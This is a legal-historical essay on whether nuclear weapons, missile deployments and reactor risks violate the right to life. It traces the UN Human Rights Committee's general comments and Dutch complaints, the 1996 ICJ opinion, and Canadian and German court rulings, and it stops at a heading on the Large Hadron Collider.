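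France also had more at stake than the others. It was testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific, and it had recently become the only nuclear-armed state to accept the Committee's power to hear individual complaints. The French delegate mentioned this acceptance with some pride in the same speech, but did not connect it with the comment.

Britain's delegate said the Committee had done "a splendid job" and never mentioned the comment. Yet later in the speech, under a different agenda item, he gave "increasingly awful weapons of destruction" as the obvious example of a technology that threatened human rights, and regretted the resources they absorbed. These remarks were very close to the third paragraph of the Committee's comment.

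The Soviet delegate, by contrast, strongly backed the Committee's work in this area and hoped it would keep fighting against nuclear war. A year later, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 52nd meeting* (1985), the Polish delegate called the comment especially noteworthy and listed duties for states that included keeping the arms race out of space. The Committee had written nothing about space, but the Soviet bloc was campaigning at the time against American plans for missile defence there.

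The Soviet Union risked little by praising the comment. The Committee wanted the possession of nuclear weapons to count as a crime against humanity, and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of them, but no individual could yet bring a complaint against it to the Committee. The reactions are therefore better evidence of alliances than of whether the Committee had read Article 6 correctly.

The Committee stood by its position. In his letter of April 1986, its chairman, Andreas Mavrommatis, repeated the call for a ban and asked the Secretary-General to send both comments to every UN member. As late as 2010, the Committee told governments in its guidelines to take account of the 1984 comment when they reported on Article 6. It discusses these periodic reports with each government, which is its main opportunity to use a general comment.

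Scholars disagree about the legal weight of general comments like this one. Clark quotes a survey by Kerstin Mechlem, who found that some writers give them no legal value, while others see the committees as the most authoritative interpreters of their treaties. Nowak takes the second view.

### The International Court of Justice in 1996

The General Assembly later asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, for an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Advisory opinions do not bind states. Philippe Sands, arguing for Solomon Islands, relied on the 1984 comment. According to Clark, the Court ignored it in the opinion of July 1996, but it did deal with the right to life.

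The Court held that the Covenant's protection "does not cease in times of war", rejecting some governments' argument that the Covenant was meant for peacetime and had no bearing on the use of weapons in war. It said the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life applies in principle during hostilities too. But in a war, the law of armed conflict determines what counts as arbitrary, because it is the *lex specialis*, the body of law made for that situation.

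For example, the law of armed conflict allows a soldier to shoot an enemy soldier in battle, so that killing is not arbitrary, whereas shooting a prisoner is. Whether a nuclear strike violates the right to life likewise depends first on whether it breaks a rule of that law, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Article 6 may give the victims of an unlawful strike a human rights claim, but on the Court's reasoning it cannot outlaw a strike that the law of armed conflict permits.

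The Court then found that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. It could not decide whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake, so it also remained unsettled whether such use would violate the right to life.

This reasoning applies only to hostilities. Testing a weapon on a Pacific atoll in peacetime and keeping a warhead in a bunker are not acts of war, so the law of armed conflict does not determine what counts as an arbitrary deprivation of life. Peacetime activities like these make up most of the list that the Committee condemned in 1984. But the General Assembly had asked only about the threat or use of nuclear weapons, so the Court did not rule on whether testing or possessing them violates the right to life.

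Lawyers still argue about how far the law of armed conflict displaces Article 6. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee described the two as "complementary, not mutually exclusive", but it accepted that killing that complies with the law of armed conflict is generally not arbitrary. In practice, this is close to the Court's position.

### The 2018 replacement

General Comment No. 36 replaced both earlier comments in autumn 2018. Nuclear weapons had previously had their own comment. The new one covers them in one of its seventy paragraphs, just after a paragraph that covers autonomous weapons.

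In 1984 the Committee called nuclear weapons a threat to the right to life. In the new text, it wrote that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction, and nuclear weapons in particular, is "incompatible with respect for the right to life". This is a conclusion about Article 6 that the Committee had not reached in 1984, and Clark considers the new text more emphatic. He is right about threat and use, but the Committee did not find that making, testing or possessing the weapons is incompatible with the right. It also weakened its position on crime. It had wanted everything from production to use recognised as crimes against humanity, but now said only that threat or use "may amount to a crime under international law". Clark points out that "may" could mean that only some uses are crimes or that the law is still developing, and that it is unclear whether the criminal would be a person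 or a state.

The appeal to rid the world of nuclear weapons became a list of duties. States parties "must" stop the weapons spreading, refrain from developing, producing, testing, acquiring, stockpiling, selling, transferring or using them, destroy existing stockpiles, and guard against accidental use. Both of the 1984 lists included deployment but this one does not, which could matter for a country that lets an ally keep nuclear weapons on its soil. The list ends with the words "all in accordance with their international obligations". Clark asks whether this means that states' duties depend on which weapons treaties they have joined. If so, Article 6 does not by itself oblige nuclear-armed states to give up their arsenals, since none has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. If not, they must all disarm. The first reading seems more natural, because on the second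 the phrase would add very little.

The Committee dropped its remarks about wasted money and suspicion between states, along with its appeal to states outside the Covenant. It added a duty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, which the Court had affirmed in 1996, and a duty to give "adequate reparation" to victims of testing or use. Of the duties in either text, reparation comes closest to one an individual could enforce, because the state would owe it to particular people. The Committee's footnote cites its 2015 criticism of France, by which time 98.3 per cent of claims over the Pacific tests had failed. But the duty covers only people whose right to life has been or is being harmed by testing or use, so a claimant would still have to prove that connection.

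Campaigners had some influence on this wording. Clark counted 173 submissions on the draft of July 2017, including 107 from non-governmental organisations and 23 from states. That draft had the word "threat" in square brackets because the Committee had not decided whether to keep it. Two lawyers from anti-nuclear groups, Daniel Rietiker and John Burroughs, urged the Committee to keep both "threat" and the passage on reparation, and it did. It did not adopt their proposal to insert "lawful" before the "measures" that states must take against proliferation. Presumably they wanted to prevent governments from citing the right to life to justify bombing another country's nuclear plants.

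Several nuclear-armed states argued during the drafting that weapons of mass destruction were outside the Covenant's scope, according to the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*. France had made much the same objection in 1984. The United States attacked the Committee's authority more generally, saying that the parties had never empowered it to determine their treaty obligations and that anyone who saw gaps in the Covenant should propose an amendment. That is a fair argument against treating a general comment as new law. It is less persuasive against the Committee giving its opinion on what "arbitrarily" or "protected by law" means, since the Committee can hardly review states' reports without interpreting those terms.

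The word "threat" may be the most far-reaching in the paragraph. In *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons* (Clark, Smith and colleagues, 2021), Ariana Smith of the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American disarmament group, defends its inclusion. She defines a threat as a credible assertion, explicit or implied, that a state is ready to use force if another state does a certain thing. She argues that having nuclear weapons is enough to make almost any threat credible. Her example is President Trump's warning in 2017 that the United States might have to "totally destroy North Korea".

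On that definition, an ordinary policy of nuclear deterrence would probably also be a threat, since it works by letting an enemy know that an attack could bring a nuclear reply. The Committee did not write this, and the International Court had expressly avoided ruling on deterrence in 1996. If the Committee did mean it, every nuclear-armed party to the Covenant that relies on deterrence is acting against Article 6 all the time.

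## Dutch citizens against nuclear missiles: E.W. (1993) and Aalbersberg (2006)

In December 1979 NATO ministers decided to station 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, 464 of them cruise missiles. The Netherlands was to host 48 of the cruise missiles at an air base near Woensdrecht, close to the Belgian border. Hundreds of thousands of people in the Netherlands demonstrated against the plan. In June 1984 the government agreed to take the missiles unless the United States and the Soviet Union reached an arms control agreement by 1 November 1985. They did not, and on 4 November the Netherlands concluded a treaty with the United States. Parliament approved it by 79 votes to 69 in the lower house and 45 to 28 in the Senate (*Deployment of cruise missiles in Europe*, 1987).

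Builders converted the base at Woensdrecht between April 1986 and November 1987. On 8 December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished missiles of this kind. The Netherlands called off the deployment before any cruise missiles had arrived.

In November 1990, 6,588 Dutch citizens complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. They conceded that the violation at Woensdrecht had ended with the INF Treaty. But they argued that the Optional Protocol also covers past violations, and that the Netherlands had never admitted this one or offered a remedy.

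### The cruise missile case in the Dutch courts

The complainants were among some 20,000 people who had already sued the state in a case coordinated by a foundation called Ban the Cruise Missiles. In May 1986, the District Court in The Hague held that it had no jurisdiction. In December 1987, three weeks after the INF Treaty was signed, the Court of Appeal also declined to examine the agreement with the United States. It reasoned that only parliament could check a treaty against the country's other international obligations, so it assumed the agreement was lawful.

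In November 1989 the Dutch Supreme Court called that reasoning mistaken and examined the arguments itself. According to the abstract of the ruling, *Stichting Verbiedt de Kruisraketten (SVK) and Others* (1997), the questions before it included whether the missiles endangered the lives of Dutch citizens, whether a higher risk of nuclear accident or war was relevant, and whether deployment violated Article 6 of the Covenant. The court concluded that neither deploying the missiles nor using them as the treaty provided would violate international law. The complainants lost, but they got a ruling on the substance of their case, which they later did not get in Geneva. Judges in Canada and West Germany also heard similar challenges in the 1980s.

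### A base as a target

The complainants mainly argued to the Committee that a missile base makes the people around it a target. They thought it reasonable to assume that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had put Woensdrecht on its list of possible nuclear targets by the time the base was ready. They cited World Health Organization and United States Army documents on the effects of such weapons. On their figures, fallout from one cruise missile would kill everyone in an area of 90 square kilometres and 55 per cent of the people in an area of 120 square kilometres. The missile's explosive power was 150 to 200 kilotons, at least ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

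The citizens also argued that the state was making them accessories to a crime against humanity. The Committee had written in 1984 that states should recognise the deployment of nuclear weapons as such a crime. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, accomplices in a common plan to commit such a crime share responsibility for it. The government found it implausible that these citizens would ever have to help deploy or use a missile. The citizens' lawyer pointed to Article 97 of the Dutch constitution, under which the state can require any citizen to take part in defending the country.

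Finally, they complained about nuclear weapons that they said were actually in the Netherlands: naval explosives, artillery, Lance missiles and weapons for F-16 aircraft.

### The argument from *Soering*

Because no one had died, the complainants needed a rule under which exposing people to danger is itself a violation. They took it from *Soering v. United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in July 1989. Jens Soering was a German whom Virginia wanted to try for murder. The Court held that Britain would violate the Convention by extraditing him, because he would run a real risk of inhuman treatment on death row. Sending him into that risk was enough, even though British officials would not have mistreated him themselves. The complainants reasoned that the Dutch government had likewise put them at real risk of a nuclear attack. They added that nobody has to accept the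 risk of an enemy's response when the government has created that risk by breaking international law.

The analogy with Soering has some force. In both cases a foreign state would make the final decision, so the Netherlands could not escape responsibility merely because somebody else would fire the missile. But Soering was one identified man, a prosecutor already intended to seek the death penalty, and he would go to death row if he was convicted and sentenced to death. An attack on Woensdrecht required a war that both alliances were trying to avoid.

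In July 1993 the Committee accepted that a state may violate the Covenant by sending someone into a real risk. The case concerned a man whom Canada had extradited to Pennsylvania, where he faced execution. The Committee had rejected the Dutch complaint three months earlier, presumably because of the kind of risk involved rather than any objection to this principle.

The Dutch government argued that no risk had arisen, because the missiles never came, and that a decision cannot violate anyone's rights unless somebody carries it out. This was a weak reply to the claim about the base, since the government had carried out every step except the last. It also didn't address the claim about the other weapons. The government's answer to that claim was that the complainants had not exhausted domestic remedies, because the Dutch courts had considered only the 48 cruise missiles. Their lawyer replied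 that the Supreme Court had ruled in general terms and that another lawsuit would be pointless.

The government's better argument was that every citizen has an interest in not being exposed to an enemy's response in a war, but that this interest does not make every citizen a victim.

### What the Committee decided in 1993

The Committee's own reasoning takes up three paragraphs. In the first (6.2), it quoted its 1984 description of nuclear weapons and remarked that complaints are not the place for a public debate about disarmament, but it did not say what follows from this. If this had barred complaints about nuclear policy, the Committee could have stopped there, but it went on to ask whether the complainants were victims. It has also ruled on the death penalty, another public policy, in many individual complaints. The remark therefore makes most sense as a warning that nobody can use the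 procedure simply to get an opinion on a policy.

In paragraph 6.3 the Committee held that the number of complainants did not make the complaint an *actio popularis*. The complainants' lawyer had argued that otherwise the Covenant would be useless against large-scale violations. He was clearly right, since a state would be safer from complaints if it harmed more people. But the government's objection had been less about the number of complainants than about an interest that all citizens share, and the Committee addressed that in the next paragraph.

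In paragraph 6.4, the Committee applied the victim test by asking whether preparing for the missiles, or having nuclear weapons in the country, had violated the complainants' right to life or was about to, in a way "specific to each of them". It found that neither the preparations at Woensdrecht between June 1984 and December 1987 nor the continuing presence of other nuclear weapons met this test.

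The Committee held that weapons actually on Dutch soil did not make the complainants victims either, so they would probably have lost even if all 48 cruise missiles had arrived. It did not adopt the government's argument that an empty base endangers nobody.

The words "specific to each of them" could mean only that each complainant must personally face a serious enough danger, however many others face it too, or that the danger must single the complainants out from everybody else. The first meaning fits better with paragraph 6.3, because thousands of people can hardly all be singled out. It is also the more sensible rule, because a government that poisoned a city's water supply would wrong each resident, even though they all faced the same danger.

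But on the first meaning, the Committee should have considered how much danger each person was in, and it gave no sign of doing so. Someone living next to the runway had a stronger claim than someone about 250 kilometres away in Groningen, at least in an attack limited to the base. The Committee treated all 6,588 people alike and did not mention where any of them lived. Their lawyer had offered statements from them on how the missiles affected each of them, but the Committee did not discuss these. It concluded only that their right to life had been neither violated nor under imminent prospect of violation, without repeating the phrase about each of them. So it may have thought that nuclear war was too unlikely, in which case the phrase added nothing.

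### Why a shared danger fails the test

Both sides in the Dutch cases cited a 1981 decision that shows the victim test working well. Twenty women had complained about a law in Mauritius that ended foreign husbands' automatic right to live there but kept foreign wives'. The Committee accepted the three women with foreign husbands as victims because their family life had already become insecure, even though the state had not deported anyone. It did not accept the other seventeen, who were easy to tell apart from the three because they were unmarried.

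Nothing comparable distinguishes one person from another under the threat of nuclear war. The evidence about missiles, alliances and false alarms is the same for everybody in the country, so a complainant who uses it to prove the danger proves it for millions of people without showing anything specific to her own situation.

A further problem is how the deaths would be distributed over time. In two imaginary towns of 10,000 people, every resident has a 1 per cent chance of being killed in any year. In one town the cause is a contaminated well, which kills about 100 people a year. In the other it is a weak dam, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of bursting and drowning everyone. Bereaved families in the town with the well can go to court within a year and bring medical records. In the town below the dam, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody will have been killed after ten years.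 Until the dam bursts, its residents have only an engineer's estimate to show a court, and none of them would survive the flood to bring a complaint afterwards.

Nuclear war resembles the dam, but its probability is harder to estimate. Engineers can test a dam and compare it with others that have failed, whereas no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so any figure for its probability is largely a matter of judgement. This lack of evidence is a real reason for the Committee to hesitate, but it would apply equally if only one person were in danger, and sharing a danger with many others does not make it any less likely to kill each person.

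Two other Dutch complainants could show that they had been personally affected, but the UN Human Rights Committee still rejected their right-to-life claims. In *A.R.U. v. The Netherlands* (1993), a man sentenced to six months in prison for refusing military service said that serving would make him an accessory to nuclear war. The Committee held that the duty to serve did not by itself make him a victim under Article 6. In *E.C.W. v. The Netherlands* (1993), a doctor complained of his conviction for sitting down on the road to the Woensdrecht base. The Committee replied that a conviction for obstructing traffic raised no issue about the right to life.

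The Committee had first made its remark about public debate in passing. In *E.C.W.* it also repeated the remark as part of its answer to the complaint. The remark became a standard reply to protesters, and in a later case in the WorldCourts database the Committee extended it to arms sales.

### Aalbersberg and the government's legal position

The next large Dutch complaint was about using nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s, the Association of Lawyers for Peace and a large group of citizens asked the District Court in The Hague to declare it unlawful for the government to take part in various kinds of nuclear attack, such as sending Dutch aircraft to bomb residential areas. They relied on humanitarian law, the part of the law of armed conflict that protects civilians.

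The case took almost ten years. In April 1993 the District Court ruled that it could hear the claim only if humanitarian law gives civilians rights they can rely on directly, and in December 1995 it appointed three experts to advise on that question. The plaintiffs appealed instead and asked for an order cancelling NATO's plans for using nuclear weapons. The Court of Appeal ruled against them in May 1999 because they had not shown a realistic and specific threat that the Dutch state would use nuclear weapons.

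The Supreme Court agreed on 21 December 2001. It relied on the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 had not found the use of nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances, and held that decisions on foreign policy and defence belong to the government. *Previous Dutch arms trade cases* (Bril, 2015) reports that the judges also thought it impossible to forbid acts that the Dutch state had never committed. Taken literally, this rule would be strange, because injunctions are often meant to stop something before it first happens, and the lack of a realistic threat was a sounder reason.

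A group of 2,084 Dutch citizens complained to the UN Human Rights Committee in August 2005, after the European Court of Human Rights had rejected their application in September 2002. They said the government put many lives at risk, including their own, by holding that the use of nuclear weapons can be lawful. They argued that their case differed from *E.W.* because it concerned the use of nuclear weapons, not their deployment. In their view, the 2001 ruling had given the government much more scope to use the weapons and might lead courts in other countries to the same conclusion.

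The government replied that the Supreme Court had only refused to say that every use of nuclear weapons is illegal. The Court had authorised nothing, and the government was no more willing to use the weapons than before. It also noted that the complainants had waited several years after the ruling, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that they were in imminent danger. These were good points, but the government was less convincing when it added that it would never have a policy of using nuclear weapons against its own citizens on its own territory. The more plausible danger to Dutch people was retaliation, which A.R.U. had raised more than ten years earlier, along with fallout and nuclear winter.

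### Does imminence mean something different for nuclear war?

The complainants made one argument new to the Committee, that discussing imminence in connection with nuclear weapons is "of a completely different order" from discussing it in connection with anything else, and they urged the Committee to reconsider its position. They did not develop the point much, and they weakened it by claiming that the International Court had found an imminent threat of nuclear war. That Court had answered a legal question and had not estimated how likely such a war was.

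One can argue for the Dutch citizens that the Committee should ask whether waiting would make a remedy useless, rather than how soon the harm will come. A rule of imminence keeps out speculative complaints, and it normally does little harm, because someone whose danger is still remote can come back when it gets closer. A man who fears deportation, for example, can complain once the state orders him to leave. But a ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and the Committee took eleven months to reject *Aalbersberg* and 29 months to reject *E.W.*, so a complaint made only when a nuclear attack was close could not be decided in time.

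The main objection is that this would make everyone a victim. Nuclear war could begin on almost any day, so anyone within reach of the missiles could complain at any time, and the rule would no longer exclude any complaints. If a small chance of catastrophe were enough, a supporter of deterrence could also complain that disarmament exposed him to a Soviet or Russian attack, with evidence about as good as that of an opponent of the missiles. The Committee would then have to choose between two theories of how to prevent a war.

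A narrower version might survive this objection. The Committee could keep a minimum level of probability but stop requiring that the harm be near in time. It could also require complainants to identify a particular act that makes an attack more likely, such as putting weapons on high alert. The 2,084 probably would not have met this standard, because they complained about a legal opinion that had not visibly changed what the government did.

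The Committee did not discuss any of this. In July 2006 it repeated the *E.W.* test in a single paragraph and found that the complainants' arguments did not show that the state's "stance on the use of nuclear weapons" presented an existing or imminent violation specific to each of them. The decision records no dissent among the seventeen members who took part. The result was probably right on the facts, but the Committee should have answered the complainants' serious question about how the rule should work.

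### After the complaints failed

The campaigners went back to the Dutch courts. In a case that the District Court decided in 2009, the Association of Lawyers for Peace and another group asked for a declaration that the 2001 ruling was unlawful. They lost again. But Bril reports that in September 2010 the Court of Appeal in The Hague held that the first use of strategic nuclear weapons against civilian targets is in principle contrary to humanitarian law. It also said that the Supreme Court had deliberately not judged whether nuclear weapons are legal. This supports the government's statement to the Committee that the 2001 ruling had not given it any new freedom.

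Dutch law on dangers that everyone shares then changed considerably in a climate case. The foundation Urgenda sued the state over greenhouse gases, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) held that the Convention requires a state to act against environmental dangers to "the population as a whole", including dangers that will take a long time to arrive. It upheld a lower court's order for the state to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It also rejected the argument that emission cuts were a matter for politicians, because courts may decide whether the government has stayed within the law.

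This looks like the opposite of "specific to each of them", but a nuclear claim would still be harder to win. Urgenda sued under a Dutch law that lets a foundation bring a collective action, so no individual had to show that climate change threatened her more than others. The state also agreed that the danger was real and that emissions had to fall. Governments had repeatedly endorsed cuts of 25 to 40 per cent for developed countries, and the court ordered only the 25 per cent minimum. In a nuclear case, the state would say that its weapons policy makes people safer, and the court would have no agreed number to enforce.

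At the UN, campaigners turned to the Universal Periodic Review, which has no victim test. Governments examine each other's human rights records every few years, and any organisation can send in evidence. For the Dutch review of 2022, a group of civil society organisations submitted *The Netherland's nuclear weapons policies and human rights law*. They wrote that the Netherlands hosts about 20 American B61 nuclear bombs at Volkel air base, which Dutch pilots would drop in a war. The government neither confirms nor denies this, but two former prime ministers, Dries van Agt and Ruud Lubbers, acknowledged in 2013 that the bombs were there.

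The organisations argued that hosting the bombs violates the right to life as the Committee interpreted it in 2018. This goes further than the Committee did, because its 2018 list of forbidden acts leaves out deployment. The organisations' objection to NATO's option of using nuclear weapons first had stronger support in the Committee's interpretation, which called both the threat and the use of such weapons incompatible with the right to life.

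They recommended that the Netherlands propose a no-first-use policy to NATO, observe meetings of the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and not adapt its next fighter aircraft to carry the bombs. The Netherlands did observe the first of those meetings, in Vienna in June 2022. But in June 2024 its new F-35s took over the nuclear task from the F-16s. The review could not have prevented this, because its recommendations are not binding.

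## National courts on missiles, reactors and a particle collider

The highest courts of Canada and Germany heard similar claims under their own constitutions and gave much fuller reasons than the Human Rights Committee did. The cases concerned cruise missile tests, the stationing of American missiles, a new type of nuclear reactor, and a particle collider that one woman feared would destroy the Earth. The objectors lost every time. But the German judges accepted that the state can violate the right to life by creating a danger, even before anyone is hurt, and they tried to say how unlikely a disaster must be for the state to be allowed to run the risk.

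### Cruise missile tests in Canada

In July 1983 the Canadian government decided to let the United States test unarmed cruise missiles in Canada (Young, 2010, *Operation Dismantle v. The Queen*). Operation Dismantle, a disarmament group, led a coalition that sued to stop the tests. The coalition relied on Section 7 of the Charter, which nobody had invoked in court over the waste at Port Hope.

The coalition described several ways the tests might lead to war. Satellites could not count such small missiles, so nobody could verify an arms control agreement that covered them. An enemy would detect a missile only about eight minutes before it struck, and might therefore set its own weapons to launch at the first warning, leaving almost no time for human judgement. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Operation Dismantle Case* adds the argument that the missile made Canada a more likely target.

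The government asked the courts to strike out the claim before trial. On such a request, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they could amount to a legal wrong. The first judge let the case go ahead, but the Federal Court of Appeal stopped it. According to the summary printed with that ruling, Section 7 guards against arbitrary government action, and the decision to allow the tests was not arbitrary. The Supreme Court of Canada's official docket, *Operation Dismantle Inc., et al. v. Her Majesty the Queen, et al*, shows that the court dismissed the coalition's appeal on 9 May 1985. No court heard evidence about the missiles. James Stark, the president of Operation Dismantle, conceded to The Peace Calendar that the case would not be easy to prove at trial.

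The government's broadest argument was that courts could not review the decision at all. The cabinet had acted under the royal prerogative, the powers that the executive holds without a statute, chiefly over defence and foreign affairs. Chief Justice Brian Dickson, writing for five of the six judges, rejected this argument. The Charter applies to the government of Canada in all matters within Parliament's authority, and Parliament can legislate on defence. The cabinet must therefore respect Charter rights in defence decisions, and a court can check whether it has.

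The coalition lost on causation instead. Dickson held that a judge must assume an allegation is true only if evidence could prove it. Every way the coalition said the tests could lead to war depended on how other governments would react, and he thought nobody could predict the decisions of sovereign states with anything close to probability. The Soviet Union might respond to hard-to-detect missiles by putting its weapons on hair-trigger alert, but it might equally build better radar. As Young summarises the judgment, the tests could just as well deter a war as help to cause one.

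Dickson was right that the claim was speculative, but that is usually a reason for a claimant to lose at trial rather than be denied one. Courts often hear expert evidence about how people will behave, such as whether merging companies will raise prices or a prisoner will reoffend. The government's case for the tests also depended on a prediction about the Soviet Union. A trial would at least have shown how good each side's evidence was. The coalition would probably still have lost, because it had to show that the tests made war more likely overall, and experts on nuclear strategy disagreed about whether such missiles raised or lowered the risk.

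### Justice Wilson's different route

Justice Bertha Wilson agreed that the claim should fail but gave separate reasons. She discussed the courts' power to review cabinet decisions in more detail than Dickson, who largely adopted what she wrote on that point. American courts sometimes decline to decide "political questions", such as disputes over foreign policy, but Wilson saw no place for this doctrine under the Charter. The coalition had asked whether the tests violated a right, not whether they were wise, and she thought the judges had a duty to answer.

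She was also more willing to believe that the coalition could prove a higher risk of war, through expert testimony or by inference from other facts. But she held that the tests would not violate Section 7 even with that proof. Governments raise and lower the risks to people's lives all the time. A high speed limit, for instance, causes more road deaths but does not violate every driver's right to life. She presumed that Section 7 does not cover dealings with other states that are not aimed at anyone in Canada, even if they slightly increase the danger to everybody. She thought the government might have to justify the tests if the military had used live warheads and endangered a particular part of the population.

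Wilson's approach is procedurally fairer, since it does not dismiss evidence that nobody has heard. But it leaves the coalition worse off than Dickson's, because better evidence might one day win such a case under his reasoning and would probably make no difference under hers. Her distinction between general and particular dangers resembles the Human Rights Committee's phrase "specific to each of them", though she at least explained why she drew it.

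The speed limit is an imperfect comparison, because the people who face that risk also benefit from faster journeys, and the number of deaths stays within a known range. Wilson did not say how large a general risk would have to be to overcome her presumption, though a policy that gave everyone in Canada a one in ten chance of dying would still be a general one.

### American missiles in West Germany

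West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with a similar problem seventeen months before the Canadian judgment, in *Pershing II and Cruise Missile ... Decision I* (1983). Under NATO's 1979 plan, West Germany was to take 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 96 cruise missiles. On 22 November 1983 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted 286 to 225 to support the deployment. A group of citizens asked the court for a temporary order against it, and the court refused on 16 December.

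The complainants relied on Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, which protects life and physical integrity. They feared that in a crisis the Soviet Union would strike the missile sites first, or that a technical fault would make it retaliate against an attack that had never happened. The court accepted that endangering life can sometimes violate the right, but it held the complaints inadmissible.

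One reason was that the court knew of no reliable method for working out how much the missiles had increased the danger, which might have existed already or arisen without them. In earlier cases about nuclear power stations, scientists had been able to examine the main sources of risk. Here the risk depended on what the Soviet leadership would decide as world politics changed.

The court also had no legal standard for judging whether the missiles would deter an attack or provoke one. The constitution makes the government and parliament responsible for defence, so the court left the decision to them, including how to weigh risks that nobody can estimate.

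### When another state makes the final choice

The judges then assumed for the sake of argument that the missiles did increase the danger. They held that Germany would still not be responsible under the constitution, because the decisive cause would be an independent decision in Moscow that Germany could not control in law or in practice. Germany's responsibility generally ends where a foreign state's will fundamentally shapes the event.

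Their best argument for this rule was that, without it, Germany would have to adapt its policy to the wishes of foreign governments. If a likely Soviet attack could make a German defence measure unconstitutional, a hostile state could get a measure struck down by threatening to attack because of it.

But the rule is too broad if it covers everything that another actor does. A city cannot control an arsonist, but it can choose not to store ammunition next to a school. Similarly, West Germany could decide whether to have these targets on its soil, even though it could not decide whether the Soviet Union would attack. States also have to protect people from criminals, who make their own choices too, although a state has police to restrain criminals and no such power over a foreign army. The court put much weight on this lack of control and less on Germany's control over its own contribution.

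The fear of a mistaken launch fits the court's reasoning least well. If a false warning from a Soviet computer triggers a launch, the disaster results partly from a fault that nobody chose. The court answered that the Soviet Union would have chosen to rely on a system prone to failure. That is true, but relying on such a system is a choice in a much weaker sense than deliberately attacking Germany.

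The judges left open whether a state can sometimes remain responsible despite a foreign decision. The *Soering* judgment of 1989 later showed that it can under the Convention, since Britain controlled whether Soering went to death row. That case also did not raise the problem of hostile threats, because protecting him did not let an enemy dictate how Britain defended itself.

A year later, the Greens in parliament argued that the government had violated parliament's rights by consenting to the same Pershing II missiles without a statute. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this argument too, reasoning in its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984) that a decision does not require legislation merely because it is important for the country, and that the government has its own democratic legitimacy.

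### The fast breeder reactor at Kalkar

The court had set out its general approach to technological risk in 1978, in a case about a fast breeder power station at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder reactor turns uranium that is useless as fuel into plutonium, and can produce more fuel than it consumes. Plutonium is highly toxic when inhaled and can be used in bombs. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a 300-megawatt prototype, and a farmer who lived about a kilometre away sued to have the permit cancelled.

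He lost in the first court, but in August 1977 the appeal judges asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act was valid insofar as it allowed breeder reactors. They thought parliament itself should have made more detailed decisions about such a dangerous technology, and they feared the country would need police-state methods to guard large amounts of plutonium.

The farmer's estimates appear in the Federal Constitutional Court's *快滋生反應器核電廠案* (1978), a Chinese translation of the full judgment. He argued that a serious accident could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer and 10,000 of bone cancer from inhaled plutonium alone. He also warned that one prototype would lead to many more breeder reactors, as many as 120 by 2025.

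The court unanimously upheld the Act. It held that the state's duty to protect life obliges the legislature to make rules that keep dangers from developing. How much the rules must do depends on the kind of danger, how close it is, how many people it could affect and what protection already exists. Because the consequences of a nuclear accident are so severe, even a small probability of one obliges the state to act.

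The court held that the authorities may license a reactor only if, by the current state of science and technology, serious harm to life, health or property is "practically excluded". It reasoned that requiring the law to rule out harm with absolute certainty would ban almost every technology and ignore the limits of human knowledge, since knowledge drawn from experience can always turn out to be wrong. The court therefore accepted estimates based on "practical reason", the judgement of a sensible person who takes the best available science seriously but does not wait for certainty.

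German lawyers use the term residual risk for the uncertainty that remains beyond that threshold, after every precaution that science can justify. The court called this risk inescapable and said that all citizens must bear it as a "socially adequate" burden. It distinguished residual risk from residual damage, which is injury that scientists expect a plant's normal operation to cause. The authorities could not license a plant if the expected injury would violate the rights of some of its neighbours, but they could license one that is safe by all the available evidence, even though nobody can prove that it will never fail.

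The standard is stricter than the phrase "practical reason" suggests. The more serious the possible harm, the less likely it must be. If science shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, the authorities must refuse the permit. The safety requirements must also keep up with new knowledge. According to *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), an English version of part of the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, parliament was allowed to write the Act in general terms partly because fixed rules would soon be out of date. All state bodies must try to recognise dangers early, and parliament may have to reconsider its decision if circumstances change.

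The court left the political branches to decide whether breeder reactors would do more good than harm, as it later did with the missiles. It reasoned that only the future would show the answer and that the law had no criteria for deciding in advance.

Both opponents and supporters of nuclear power have argued about where this threshold should lie. *Wehrt euch, leistet Widerstand*, by the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union, argues instead that the right to life forbids even calculated risks to bystanders, and that the state must exclude them altogether. It cites a Freiburg administrative court in support. Taken literally, this would also forbid railways and chemical plants. But the group's point about bystanders is serious, because "all citizens" do not bear the risk equally. A farmer a kilometre from the reactor has far more to lose than somebody in Munich.

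Nuklearia's *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a flyer from an association that supports nuclear power, quotes the passage on practical reason to argue that Germany may not ban nuclear energy arbitrarily. This stretches the ruling, because the judges held that the constitution allows parliament to accept a residual risk, not that it requires parliament to do so.

The court also never put a number on "practically excluded", and small risks add up. If each reactor has a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic accident in any year, the chance of at least one catastrophe among 120 reactors running for forty years is nearly 5 per cent. The judges considered only the prototype, because the government said that it would not decide on large-scale use until the 1990s at the earliest. This was a fair reading of the case, but a country that approves reactors one at a time can reach a total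 risk that nobody approved.

Builders finished the Kalkar breeder reactor in 1985, but it never went into operation. The federal government abandoned it in 1991, and the site is now an amusement park.

### The Large Hadron Collider

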